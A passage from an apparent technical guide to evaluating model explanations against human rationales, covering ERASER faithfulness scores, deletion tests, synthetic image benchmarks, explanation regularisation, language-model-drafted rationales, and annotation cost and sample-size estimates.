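| High | A: faithful explanation; B: model trained to imitate | Explain the model with a method that the training did not target | Agreement is high again | Agreement is much lower |
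| High | A: method drawn to objects; B: model trained to imitate | Explain a similar model trained without rationales | Agreement stays high | Agreement falls |

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a review is positive. Removing the five words highlighted by the explanation lowers its confidence to 50%, while removing five words marked by human annotators lowers it only to 93%. The highlighted words matter to the model, so the explanation probably disagrees with the annotators because the model relies on different evidence than they do. If neither removal has much effect, the review may contain the same evidence twice, and removing both sets of words together would test this.

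### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores

DeYoung and colleagues turn this kind of test into two scores. Let *p*(*x*) be the model's confidence in its predicted label given the whole text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness score = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency score = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

If the model's confidence is 0.95 on the whole text, 0.88 without the rationale and 0.90 on the rationale alone, the comprehensiveness score is 0.07 and the sufficiency score is 0.05. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the prediction depended on the rationale, but a low sufficiency score is good because it means the rationale alone nearly preserves the model's confidence.

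Carton and colleagues define sufficiency the other way round:

sufficiency score = 1 − max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone))

This gives 0.95 in the example, and high is good. Anyone who confuses the two versions will rank the explanation methods backwards.

Both scores are calculated from a definite set of words, but many methods give every word a number instead. DeYoung and colleagues handle this by taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaging the results. The scores can also be negative. On MultiRC, LIME's average sufficiency score was −0.079, so the model was more confident, on average, when it saw only LIME's highest-ranked words than when it saw the whole passage.

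### When agreement and faithfulness favour different methods

ERASER's results include both agreement with people (AUPRC) and the two faithfulness scores.

| Dataset | Method | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
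| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

All the methods explain the same classifier on each dataset, so differences in their scores come from the methods. On Movie Reviews, attention matches the human rationales much better than LIME does, but removing LIME's top words lowers the classifier's confidence more. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would choose attention, which is probably less faithful. On e-SNLI, LIME does better on both measures, and attention's top words are less sufficient than random ones.

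LIME had a higher comprehensiveness score than attention on all seven ERASER datasets but agreed more closely with human annotators on only two. Attention's lead in agreement on Evidence Inference and BoolQ is doubtful, but even excluding those datasets, agreement was a poor guide to which method was more faithful.

The comparison may be somewhat biased towards LIME, because both LIME and the comprehensiveness score depend on how the model responds to altered texts. On Movie Reviews, LIME and attention have almost equal sufficiency scores, so the evidence for LIME there comes only from comprehensiveness.

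### How human rationales score

Carton and colleagues applied the same tests to human rationales from six datasets (WikiAttack, SST, Movie Reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI), using four types of model: logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (an older neural network that reads words in order) and RoBERTa (a language model similar to BERT). If human rationales were a gold standard for explaining models, they should score well across all the datasets and models.

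Human rationales often scored poorly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but on five of the six datasets human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests. Their comprehensiveness scores were between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and very low for the simpler models. An explanation identical to the human rationale would have had the same scores, despite agreeing perfectly with people.

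A good rationale can get a poor score. In one e-SNLI example, a man "sits on a couch" in the first sentence and "is laying down on the couch" in the second. Carton and colleagues consider the human rationale sufficient because the contrast between "sits" and "laying" is enough to show a contradiction. But its sufficiency score was 0.002 (where 1 is best), apparently because the model had not learned that contrast. Its comprehensiveness score was 0.999, so the model's prediction did depend on the marked words, along with others.

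The scores also depend on what the model predicts when it sees no text at all. In the earlier example, a sufficiency score of 0.95 looks excellent. Suppose, however, that the model's confidence is already 0.85 on an empty input. An empty rationale would then have a sufficiency score of 1 − (0.95 − 0.85) = 0.90. Carton and colleagues rescale the score so that an empty rationale gets 0 and the full text gets 1:

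normalised sufficiency = (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5

The raw scores, 0.95 for sufficiency and 0.07 for comprehensiveness, suggest that the rationale is almost perfectly sufficient but hardly necessary. Normalisation changes both conclusions. The rationale supplies only half of the confidence that the text adds. Removing text should lower the model's confidence by at most 0.10, from 0.95 to 0.85. Dividing the comprehensiveness score by this maximum turns 0.07 into 0.7, so removing the rationale causes most of the possible fall.

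Normalisation explained some odd results. In WikiAttack, rationales for "no attack", which are mostly empty, had looked more sufficient than rationales for personal attacks, but their normalised sufficiency was much lower. In FEVER, removing the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but this difference largely disappeared after normalisation. The corresponding difference between negative and positive film reviews remained, so the model's default prediction can't explain it.

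The normalised score becomes unstable when the model is almost as confident on an empty input as on the full text. If the model were 0.94 confident on an empty input, a change of only 0.005 in its confidence on the rationale would move the score by 0.5. If the model is at least as confident on an empty input as on the full text, the ratio has no useful meaning. Evaluators should count such cases and report them separately.

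Small differences in score between explanation methods also call for caution because the scores vary during training. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after about one pass through the training data, but the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the human rationales kept changing, considerably on some datasets. A comparison is worth repeating on several training runs before concluding that one method is better.

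Carton and colleagues then removed random words from the human rationales, a few at a time, and measured how quickly sufficiency and comprehensiveness fell. In Movie Reviews, WikiAttack and SST, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness quickly. They infer that these rationales are redundant, meaning that several of the marked words are each enough for the prediction. The pattern was reversed in e-SNLI, which suggests that the marked words there support the prediction only in combination.

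The meaning of low recall depends on the dataset. On Movie Reviews, a faithful explanation might highlight only half of the human rationale because that half is enough for the model's prediction. On e-SNLI, a missing word is more likely to be a real omission.

### Whether deletion is a fair test

Deleting words or pixels creates inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. A rationale without its context is often an ungrammatical string of words, and ordinary photographs don't have black patches. The model's confidence might fall because the input is strange, even if the missing part was unimportant.

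The simplest way to check whether a score only reflects how strange the text becomes when words are removed is to compare it with the score for random deletion. On Movie Reviews, removing random words gave a comprehensiveness score of 0.058, compared with 0.187 for removing words chosen by LIME, so strangeness alone is unlikely to explain LIME's score. This control is imperfect because removing a whole phrase may distort a sentence differently from removing scattered words.

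Another reply is to vary what replaces the missing part. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* compared deleting the context of human rationales with masking it, using four language models, and obtained similar sufficiency scores, so the result doesn't depend much on which method is used. But both methods could produce unnatural inputs that affect the model similarly.

Researchers can also retrain the model on the reduced inputs, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. Carton and colleagues compared RoBERTa trained and tested on full texts with the same model tested on rationales alone, and with a new model both trained and tested on rationales. On four of the six datasets, at least one of these alternatives was more accurate than the full-text model. Human rationales evidently contain much of the information needed for these tasks. However, the retrained model is a different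 model, so its accuracy can't show which words the original used. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* raises this objection to retraining tests for images.

The best solution is to include inputs with missing parts in the training data from the start, as *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does with computer-generated images. The evaluator can then test the same model that learned from those inputs. This requires control over training, so it can't help with a model someone else has already trained.

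Sufficiency is hard to interpret even if shortening the text causes no problems. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* gives an example from SST in which a model was more confident that a sentence was positive when it saw only "the greatest family-oriented" than when it saw the whole sentence, because the rest of the sentence pulled the prediction towards "negative". The paper proposes renaming the score "contextual impact", since it depends on the unmarked words as well as on the rationale. Across datasets, the average score was generally positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size. A sufficiency score near zero may mean that the context was irrelevant or that its effects cancelled out.

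The same paper found that texts with a high contextual impact tended to receive correct predictions. This follows partly from how the score is defined, as *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone), where *p* is the model's confidence in the correct label. The score can be high only if the model is confident in that label on the full text.

### When the model is correct and confident

An evaluator might hope to make agreement scores easier to interpret by scoring only confident, correct predictions. If just one sentence in an article answers a question, and the model answers correctly, it probably used that sentence, so an explanation that points elsewhere is probably wrong.

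This argument is reasonable when no other cue reveals the answer, and leaving out wrong predictions is sensible in any case. But a model that relies on a shortcut can be both correct and confident. For instance, the Fisher vector classifier recognised most boats while relying on the water beneath them.

Evaluating explanations only for correct predictions can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. In a set of 1,000 boat photographs, 950 might show the boat on water and 50 might show it on a trailer. A classifier that detects only water would get the first 950 right. An evaluator who kept only correct predictions would discard the 50 photographs that expose the shortcut.

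Such shortcuts are common. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* cites classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and others that detect a "herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape. For text, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* mentions argument-detection classifiers that learn the vocabulary of particular topics instead.

The evaluator therefore needs examples where the shortcut and the human evidence conflict, such as boats on trailers and water without boats. If the model still classifies these correctly, a high agreement score on ordinary photographs is much better evidence that the explanation is faithful.

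When a model's prediction is wrong, a higher agreement score may not mean a more useful explanation. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, both the classifier trained on human rationales and the ordinary attention model misclassified some reviews. The sentences highlighted by the rationale-trained classifier tended to support its wrong answer, while the attention model's more often supported the correct label. The attention model's explanations might therefore score higher against human rationales for the correct label, even though they give less insight into the mistake. The researchers noticed this in only a few examples, so the pattern may not hold generally.

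### Methods that highlight objects whatever the model does

A method that outlines the main object will score well on most photographs, whatever the model learned. One way to detect this is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers. A model with random weights can't recognise cats, so if the saliency map still highlights the cat, the highlighting doesn't depend on what the model learned. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong about what the model uses.

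Another test compares the explanations for two labels in the same picture. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the explanation for "cat" should usually differ from the one for "dog". However, an ordinary image classifier detects the features of every object it knows and combines them into separate scores only in its last layer. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* argues that similar explanations for different labels are therefore unsurprising.

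CLEVR-XAI avoids this difficulty by pairing images with questions that determine which objects matter. Its 10,000 computer-generated images each show three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the mask covers only that sphere. A method that highlights every object, or whichever is most prominent, would score poorly.

The benchmark's relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total highlighting that falls inside the mask. Its relevance rank accuracy is the share of the *K* highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask, where *K* is the number of pixels in the mask, so 400 hits for a 500-pixel sphere give 0.8. Both scores are meant to be fair to maps that cover only part of an object. A map that highlights only the sphere's edge can still score 1 on mass accuracy. Its rank accuracy can be lower, because once the edge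 pixels run out, the rest of the top *K* are pixels with little or no highlighting, which may lie outside the mask.

Planted evidence works best for simple questions. CLEVR-XAI also has 100,000 complex ones, such as how many objects are to the left of the grey cube. The mask for that question could cover only the cube or include the objects to be counted. The paper acknowledges that no mask is uniquely correct and provides three alternatives for each question. Its published scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because it tried ways of combining the colour channels, ten in all, and reported the best result for each method, a choice that a user with no masks could not make.

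CLEVR-XAI's masks mark the regions of an image that a model should use, but FunnyBirds can also measure how much the model relies on each part of a bird. Its 50 artificial bird species each have a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Hesse and colleagues can produce the same image without the beak, for example, and record how much the model's output changes. They repeat this for each part and compare the changes with the importance the explanation gives to the parts. If a model recognises a species by its beak and wings and ignores its feet, a faithful explanation gives the feet little weight and scores well.

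They also test whether explanations change with the label. For each bird they choose two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with it. The explanation for each species should highlight the parts it shares with the bird. They include an image only if removing those parts affects the model's output in the expected way, so a method isn't penalised when the model doesn't distinguish the two species.

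Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods, and all of them had trouble ranking the parts by importance, even when they found the right general area. The order of the methods also changed from one network to another. The researchers suggest that a map may be too simple a description of these models.

Their test has a related weakness because it removes only one part at a time. If a model can identify a species from either the beak or the tail, removing just one may barely change the model's output, and the test would wrongly score both as unimportant.

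BAM, a benchmark that Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim introduced in 2019, compares two classifiers on the same photographs of scenes with objects pasted into them. One classifier learns to name the object and the other the scene. An explanation method that highlights the object just as strongly for both is probably responding to the picture more than to the model. This comparison directly tests the object's relative importance to the two classifiers, but it can't show exactly which pixels either one needed.

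The main limitation of all three benchmarks is that their artificial pictures are simpler than real ones. A method that fails on these benchmarks is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but one that succeeds may still fail on ordinary photographs. Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images.

### Models trained to match human rationales

Researchers sometimes train a model with a penalty for explanations that differ from the human rationale. If agreement then rises, the model may have come to rely on the same evidence as people, or it may have learned to produce explanations that match the rationales while still relying on something else.

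Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained sentiment classifiers on SST and explained the same models with several methods. They measured agreement by the area under the ROC curve, where random scores would get about 50. Attention rollout combines attention across the layers of a network, while ALTI and DecompX trace how each token contributes to the later layers.

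| Training | Attention | Attention rollout | ALTI | DecompX | Classification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 93.0 |
| Labels, with a penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 93.6 |
| Labels, with a strict limit on rollout mismatch | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 90.8 |

The penalty on attention more than doubled attention's agreement with the human rationales but hardly affected the agreement of the other explanation methods. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model learned to satisfy the penalty in its top layer while its lower layers kept using much the same words. Anyone who looked only at attention would have thought the model had come to reason more like a person.

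The strict limit on rollout raised agreement for every method, which is good evidence that the model relied more on the words people marked. However, the model also became less accurate on SST and on reviews from other sources. Forcing a model to use the evidence people marked can evidently keep it from using other helpful information.

The penalty on attention raised the average F1 on Movie Reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly. The other explanation methods showed little sign that the models relied more on human evidence. Ferreira and colleagues found that the models that relied most on the words annotators had marked did worse on outside data.

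The hate speech classifier of Eilertsen and colleagues shows a similar gap between agreement and faithfulness. Training its attention on HateXplain's rationales raised IoU F1 to 0.539, about four times the 0.130 for ordinary BERT attention. Comprehensiveness worsened slightly, from 0.447 to 0.417, while sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, so the evidence on faithfulness is mixed and doesn't show a comparable gain. The gain in agreement also depends on the measure, since AUPRC fell from 0.778 to 0.753.

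Asking people which explanation they prefer can't show whether an explanation reflects what the model used. The judges in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* favoured the rationale-trained model's explanations for 43% of 166 reviews and the other model's for 20%. But they saw only the review, the label and the highlighted sentences, so they couldn't tell which sentences the model had used.

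### When the explanation and the annotation answer different questions

An annotator and an explanation method may also disagree because they answered different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". It also distinguishes questions about a narrow class, such as huskies, from questions about a broad group, such as dogs. Fur texture may help separate a husky from a shih-tzu but do little to explain why the animal is a dog rather than a cat.

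An annotator may outline the whole dog to justify the label "dog", while the saliency map highlights only the fur because it explains why the model chose one breed over another. An evaluator can't tell from the resulting low score whether the map is faithful. The evaluator should either have the method explain the label "dog" or ask annotators to mark what distinguishes the two breeds.

The difference matters when there are more than two possible labels. A slur may distinguish a hateful post from a normal one, while a reference to a particular group may distinguish it from a merely offensive one. HateXplain's annotators marked the words that supported their label without naming an alternative, so their rationales could mix both kinds of evidence. The problem largely disappears with only two labels, because any confidence that "positive" loses must go to "negative".

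Elisha and colleagues propose four measures of faithfulness for such questions. To test a map that explains why the model chose class A over class B, they black out the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step they compute

*p*(B) − *p*(A),

and they combine the results into the area under a curve. A good map makes the model switch its preference to B quickly. An ordinary deletion test follows only *p*(A), so it can't distinguish evidence for A over B from evidence that supports both. The other three measures cover a class against the rest of its group, a group as a whole, and one group against another.

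The study tested ten explanation methods, adapting them to each question where necessary. For the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all four measures ranked the five methods in the same order, with Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) first and integrated gradients last. The study therefore gives good reasons to match the explanation to the question, but less evidence that the question changes which method is best. Three of the four researchers had helped develop IIA, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

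IIA ranked only third for ResNet-50 on CDROP, an older contrastive measure. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is unreliable, partly because IIA's maps look focused and do well on other measures. That reasoning is weak, because the measures are supposed to establish whether such maps are faithful. Their more direct criticism is that CDROP depends on the number of zero-scored pixels in a map, which varies between methods for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

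Repeating the tests with blurring and random noise instead of black pixels gave consistent trends. However, none of the four measures uses human annotations. A map that passes them better explains the model's preference between two classes, but people might still have marked different regions.

### Words that language models mark themselves

A language model can list the words that supposedly led to its answer, but the list is also generated text. Even if nobody trained the model on rationales, it may have learned from its training data which words people usually consider important. Its list can then agree with human rationales even when those words had little effect on its answer.

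Studies disagree about how well these lists match human rationales. Brandl and Eberle found that, for film reviews, the lists matched human rationales better than gradient-based explanations did. According to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found that methods that score the input tokens agreed better with human rationales than the models' own lists did, and were also more faithful. The result probably depends on the models, tasks and scoring methods used in each study.

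In *X-MuTeST* (2026), three language models missed much of the human rationale for the Hindi post, which suggests that agreement on English reviews may be a poor guide to agreement in other languages. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), annotators approved of a language model's rationales, but their approval can't show whether the model would have used those words to classify the sentence.

The removal test works for these lists as well. The evaluator deletes the listed words and asks the model to classify the text again, in a new conversation so that it can't refer back to its earlier answer. The evaluator then compares the change in confidence with the change caused by deleting the same number of random words. If the provider doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, the evaluator can ask many times and count how often the answer changes.

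It also helps to ask a second language model which words support the same label. If its list predicts the first model's behaviour as well as the first model's own list does, the first model's list may reflect general knowledge of the task and offer no special insight into that model.

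## Collecting new annotations: time, money and sample size

An evaluator may have to collect new annotations if no public dataset covers the task or language, or if the existing rationales leave out too much evidence. The cost depends on how long each item takes, what annotators earn, how many people mark each item, and how small a difference between explanation methods the evaluation has to detect.

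### How much time marking adds to labelling

Zaidan and colleagues also timed the two students (A1 and A2) and two researchers (AX and AY) whose film review rationales they compared. Each person labelled 50 reviews, marked rationales in another 50 whose labels they already had, and did both for a third set of 50. The table converts their rates into seconds for a review of average length, about 4,100 characters. The ratios come from the unrounded rates.

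| Annotator | Label only | Rationales only | Both | Both divided by label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 62 | 97 | 98 | 1.6 |
| A2 | 28 | 132 | 124 | 4.5 |
| AX | 37 | 60 | 71 | 1.9 |
| AY | 104 | 154 | 248 | 2.4 |

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, summarise this as a doubling. That is roughly right for everyone except A2, and Sullivan and colleagues' later figure of 2.5 is within the range. For a budget, the added time matters more than the ratio. A2's ratio is high mainly because A2 labelled quickly. Marking added about a minute and a half per review for A2, but nearly two and a half minutes for AY, whose ratio is much lower.

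Marking evidence adds less time than one might expect because annotators already have to read a review and notice some evidence to label it. If they mark the evidence in the same sitting, they read the review only once. Annotator A1 took 98 seconds to do both tasks together, compared with 159 seconds separately. Annotator AY saved only about nine seconds this way.

Knowing the label in advance saved A1 only about a second per review, and A2 was slightly slower with it. Asking annotators for a label can therefore be worthwhile even if the dataset already has one, since their answers show whether they agree with the label they are supposed to justify.

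Zaidan and colleagues considered film reviews almost a worst case for added annotation time, because annotators marked between 5 and 11 phrases on average to support a single yes-or-no label. They expected marking phrases to add proportionately less time when the label is harder to choose and needs fewer phrases to support it.

A later study of web search fits that prediction. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to judge how relevant a web page was to a search query. In one version, workers also copied two or three sentences from the page as a rationale for their judgment. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks took an average of 27 seconds without the rationale and 29 seconds with it.

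Those experienced workers made about half of the judgments but were only 8% of all workers. The time per task fell with practice in both versions, but more slowly in the one that asked for a rationale, so the difference should be larger in a project that gives many people a few items each. Workers also needed to provide only one short excerpt, so the two extra seconds are a poor estimate of the added time for exhaustive annotation.

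Asking workers for a rationale also made their judgments more accurate. A single worker judged a page's relevance correctly 65% of the time without a rationale and 80% of the time with one. Combining three judgments with rationales gave close to 90% accuracy, while combining five without them gave 86%. At the experienced workers' speeds, the three judgments take 87 seconds in total and the five take 135.

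### What ERASER's exhaustive annotations cost

DeYoung and colleagues give enough detail to calculate what they paid for exhaustive rationales. They used Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to hire two English speakers for the film reviews and four medical professionals for the clinical trial reports. Three Mechanical Turk workers marked each BoolQ document. The totals below exclude platform fees.

| Dataset | Annotations | Minutes each | Pay each | Total | Pay per hour |
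|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 400 | 5 | $0.71 | $283 | $8.50 |
| Evidence Inference | 125 | 31 | $13.00 | $1,625 | $25.16 |
| BoolQ | 597 | 21 | $1.50 | $896 | $4.29 |

The film review total assumes that both people marked all 200 test reviews. It may be too high, because the agreement figures for this dataset cover only 96 reviews.

DeYoung and colleagues did not expect the BoolQ task to take so long, and describe the low pay as unintended. Paying the film-review annotators' rate of $8.50 an hour would have raised the cost of BoolQ to about $1,776. The 21 minutes may include breaks, since Mechanical Turk counts all the time between accepting a task and submitting it. Still, timing a few documents first would have revealed the problem.

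Annotating film reviews and trial reports took about 6.5 minutes per thousand tokens in both cases, assuming the 125 trial reports were of average length for the dataset. This rate is a reasonable first guess for exhaustive annotation of other texts, although the BoolQ documents took at least twice as long per token. The four annotators in Zaidan and colleagues' study all worked faster, taking between one and four minutes per review, but they were allowed to skip evidence.

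### Points, boxes and outlines in images

Most published timings for images are for marking objects rather than the evidence for a label. They are still useful as a lower limit, because someone marking evidence has to decide what counts as evidence as well as where it is. The first three rows below come from *What's the point* (2015), a study of training models with cheap annotations, and the others come from *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (Cheng, Parkhi and Kirillov, 2022).

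| Marking | Time | Number in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Points on objects | 22.1 seconds per image | 1,630 images |
| Rough squiggles over objects | 34.9 seconds per image | 1,030 images |
| Full masks of all objects | 239.7 seconds per image | 150 images |
| Bounding box | 7 seconds per object | 5,140 objects |
| Box and ten yes-or-no points | 16 seconds per object | 2,250 objects |
| Polygon outline | 79.2 seconds per object | 450 objects |

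The times per image include 20 seconds for identifying the kinds of object present, so marking the points took about two seconds. The time for full masks is calculated from the outlining speed for the COCO photographs. The times for boxes and polygons also come from earlier work.

*What's the point* found that, for the same annotation time, models trained on points were more accurate than models trained on full masks. This result does not carry over directly to testing explanations, because annotating more images reduces random error but not systematic error. For example, adding more boxes would not help if each contained a lot of background. Boxes are adequate for the pointing game when objects fill most of them, but IoU usually needs an outline.

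One compromise is to combine a box with ten points. A computer picks ten random positions inside the box, and the annotator says whether each is on the object, which takes 0.9 seconds per point. Cheng and colleagues found that these answers agreed with COCO's outlines 90% of the time, and with more careful outlines of the same photographs about 95% of the time. Most disagreements were near an object's edge or where the outline was imprecise.

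An evaluator could use such points to estimate IoU without an outline. Suppose a box contains 10,000 pixels, six of the ten points are on the object, and the saliency map highlights four of those six. The object then covers roughly 6,000 pixels, of which the map highlights 4,000. If the map highlights 5,000 pixels in the whole image, the estimated IoU is

4,000 / (5,000 + 6,000 − 4,000) = 0.57.

Ten points give a very rough estimate for one image, but much of the error should cancel out in an average over hundreds of images. To give a human explanation this way, an annotator would have to judge whether each point is evidence for the label, which might take longer than 0.9 seconds per point.

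These times don't apply to radiologists, who have to find and interpret a lesion before they can outline it. A medical project should time its own experts on about ten scans before setting a budget. If a radiologist took three minutes per scan and charged $150 an hour (both assumed figures), 350 scans would cost $2,625.

### How many items to annotate

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether one explanation method has a higher mean IoU than another, and considers a difference of 0.03 worth detecting. Both methods explain the same images, so each image gives one difference between two scores. Assume that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03 (80% power). The number of images is

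*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / *d*)² = (2.80 × 0.2 / 0.03)² ≈ 350,

where *s* is the standard deviation and *d* is the difference to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power.

All the inputs are assumptions, and the required number of images is very sensitive to two of them. Halving the difference to detect, or doubling the standard deviation, quadruples it.

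| Standard deviation of the differences | To detect 0.01 | To detect 0.03 | To detect 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 785 | 88 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 3,140 | 349 | 126 |
| 0.3 | 7,064 | 785 | 283 |

A standard deviation of 0.2 is plausible but could be too low. When DeYoung and colleagues measured human agreement, the standard deviation of token F1 across documents ranged from 0.13 to 0.32, depending on the dataset. If two methods' scores each vary this much and are correlated at 0.5, the differences between them have the same standard deviation. The methods' scores may vary more or less than people's, and the spread of IoU for images may differ from that of F1 for text.

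The formula also gives the smallest difference an existing dataset can detect. With the same assumed standard deviation, the 200 test reviews in Movie Reviews are enough to detect a difference of about 0.04. Comparing many methods takes more data, because each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. Ten methods make 45 pairs, and dividing the 5% risk of a false alarm among them raises the number of images needed from 350 to about 750.

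At 79.2 seconds per outline, one person needs 7.7 hours to outline one object in each of 350 images. Having three people outline the same objects takes 23 hours in total, or about $350 at an assumed $15 an hour. The same budget would pay for one outline in each of 1,050 images. If the evaluator scores each explanation against individual annotators' masks and averages the results, using 1,050 images gives a more precise comparison because it reduces the variation between images as well as between annotators.

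One person per image is too few to measure agreement or build a graded mask. A good compromise is to have several people mark the same 50 to 100 items and one person mark each of the rest. An evaluation that needs graded masks for every item should use more annotators per item, perhaps ten, as Mohseni and colleagues did, because Sullivan and colleagues found that counts from three people were unstable.

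### Reusing markings and word lists

The cheapest option is to reuse object outlines, which cost nothing if the dataset already has them. An evaluator can test how well they substitute for human explanations by having people mark the evidence in about 50 of the images, then checking whether the explanation methods rank in the same order when scored against the outlines and against the human marks. With so few images, only large differences between the two rankings would be convincing.

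For text, a word list can mark every "great" and "terrible" automatically. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that such lists can help train a classifier. They are much less suitable for testing explanations because they ignore context. A list would mark both uses of "great" in "Great movie for a great nap!", even though the sentence is sarcastic.

Training may also need fewer human rationales than testing. Zaidan and Eisner report that rationales for a fraction of the reviews would have given much of the benefit. Joshi and colleagues found that when annotators' time was limited, marking rationales improved performance on data from other sources more than labelling extra examples did.

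The gain may partly reflect more stable training, as Ferreira and colleagues later found for their own classifiers. In one of Joshi and colleagues' comparisons, training on rationales raised accuracy on long film reviews from 89.8% to 95.5% and cut the standard deviation across three training runs from 6.8 points to 1.3. An evaluator who collects annotations for both training and evaluation has to keep the test items out of training.

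### Language-model drafts checked by people

A language model can mark thousands of texts quickly, leaving people to correct the results. Two papers from January 2026, *Learning to Explain* and *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), describe the same procedure for SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and CoLA, two datasets without human rationales.

The researchers compared four language models on HateXplain's human rationales and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then marked 30 examples by hand for each new dataset and tried seven versions of the instructions. Claude drafted rationales for about 6,400 SST-2 sentences and 2,500 CoLA sentences for training and validation. The researchers kept a draft only if Claude also gave the correct label, and they spot-checked the results.

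The drafts were much better for grammar than for sentiment. Compared with human rationales, they had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.92 on CoLA, but only 0.58 and 0.77 on SST-2. People had not marked about four in ten of the words that the model marked in film reviews. These scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the instructions that scored best.

The main text of each paper describes the test sets as independently annotated by two people. According to the appendices, however, the two people verified rationales that the language model had written. They did this for 195 SST-2 examples and 51 CoLA examples. *Learning to Explain* uses test sets of 436 SST-2 sentences and 161 CoLA sentences, so the reported agreement covers less than half of each set. Mihaila and colleagues test on 50 sentences from each dataset.

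Annotators who check a draft can see any wrong highlights on the screen, but to find missing ones they have to reread the text and judge it independently. They may also accept doubtful highlights that they would not have chosen if they were marking the text themselves.

Suppose ten words in a text are evidence, and the draft marks eight of them plus six that aren't. Two checkers delete the six wrong words, but neither notices that two are missing. They agree perfectly, but the reference is still incomplete. An explanation that highlights all ten evidence words has a precision of 0.8, while one that highlights only the eight in the reference gets a perfect score.

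Such errors could favour explanation methods that use a similar language model. LIME-LLM is a variant of LIME that uses a language model, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5, to replace hidden words instead of leaving gaps. Mihaila and colleagues compared it with integrated gradients by the area under the ROC curve. LIME-LLM scored 0.016 higher on SST-2 and 0.058 higher on CoLA, where an earlier Claude model had drafted the rationales, and 0.048 higher on HateXplain, where people had marked the text themselves. The drafts therefore don't seem to explain the higher scores, though 50 texts per dataset are too few to rule out a smaller effect.

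Having people review earlier work can still be worthwhile. In another version of the web search task, McDonnell and colleagues showed reviewers a first worker's judgment and supporting excerpt. The reviewers corrected 82% of the wrong judgments and made almost none of the right ones wrong. The 82% probably describes four reviewers combined, since it implies 96% accuracy, which matches the result for four. With a single reviewer, accuracy was 85%. The reviewers could change only the judgment and not the excerpt, so we can't tell from the study whether people would repair a faulty rationale. Reviewing took 26 seconds, only slightly less than the 29 seconds for making a judgment and finding an excerpt.

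To measure how draft annotations affect annotators, an evaluator can randomly assign people to two groups, one that marks 50 texts from scratch and one that edits drafts for the same texts. If the editors keep 90% of the drafted words but the first group marks only 60% of them, the drafts have influenced the editors. Planting mistakes in the drafts also helps. The evaluator adds some irrelevant words, removes some obvious evidence, and counts how many of each kind of mistake the editors fix.

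Machine drafts are a sensible way to produce training data. For a test set, people should mark the text before they see a draft, so that it doesn't determine their first answer. They can then check the draft for evidence they overlooked and add it, provided the dataset keeps both the original and revised annotations. This takes longer than marking the text without a draft.

### A collection protocol

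1. Run a pilot on 20 to 30 items with at least three people. Measure the time per item, the agreement between annotators, and the standard deviation of the difference between two explanation methods, then recalculate the sample size. Use the pilot to check the labels too. After a pilot, McDonnell and colleagues abandoned their first set of search topics and official relevance labels, because the labels conflicted with both the workers' judgments and a researcher's own.

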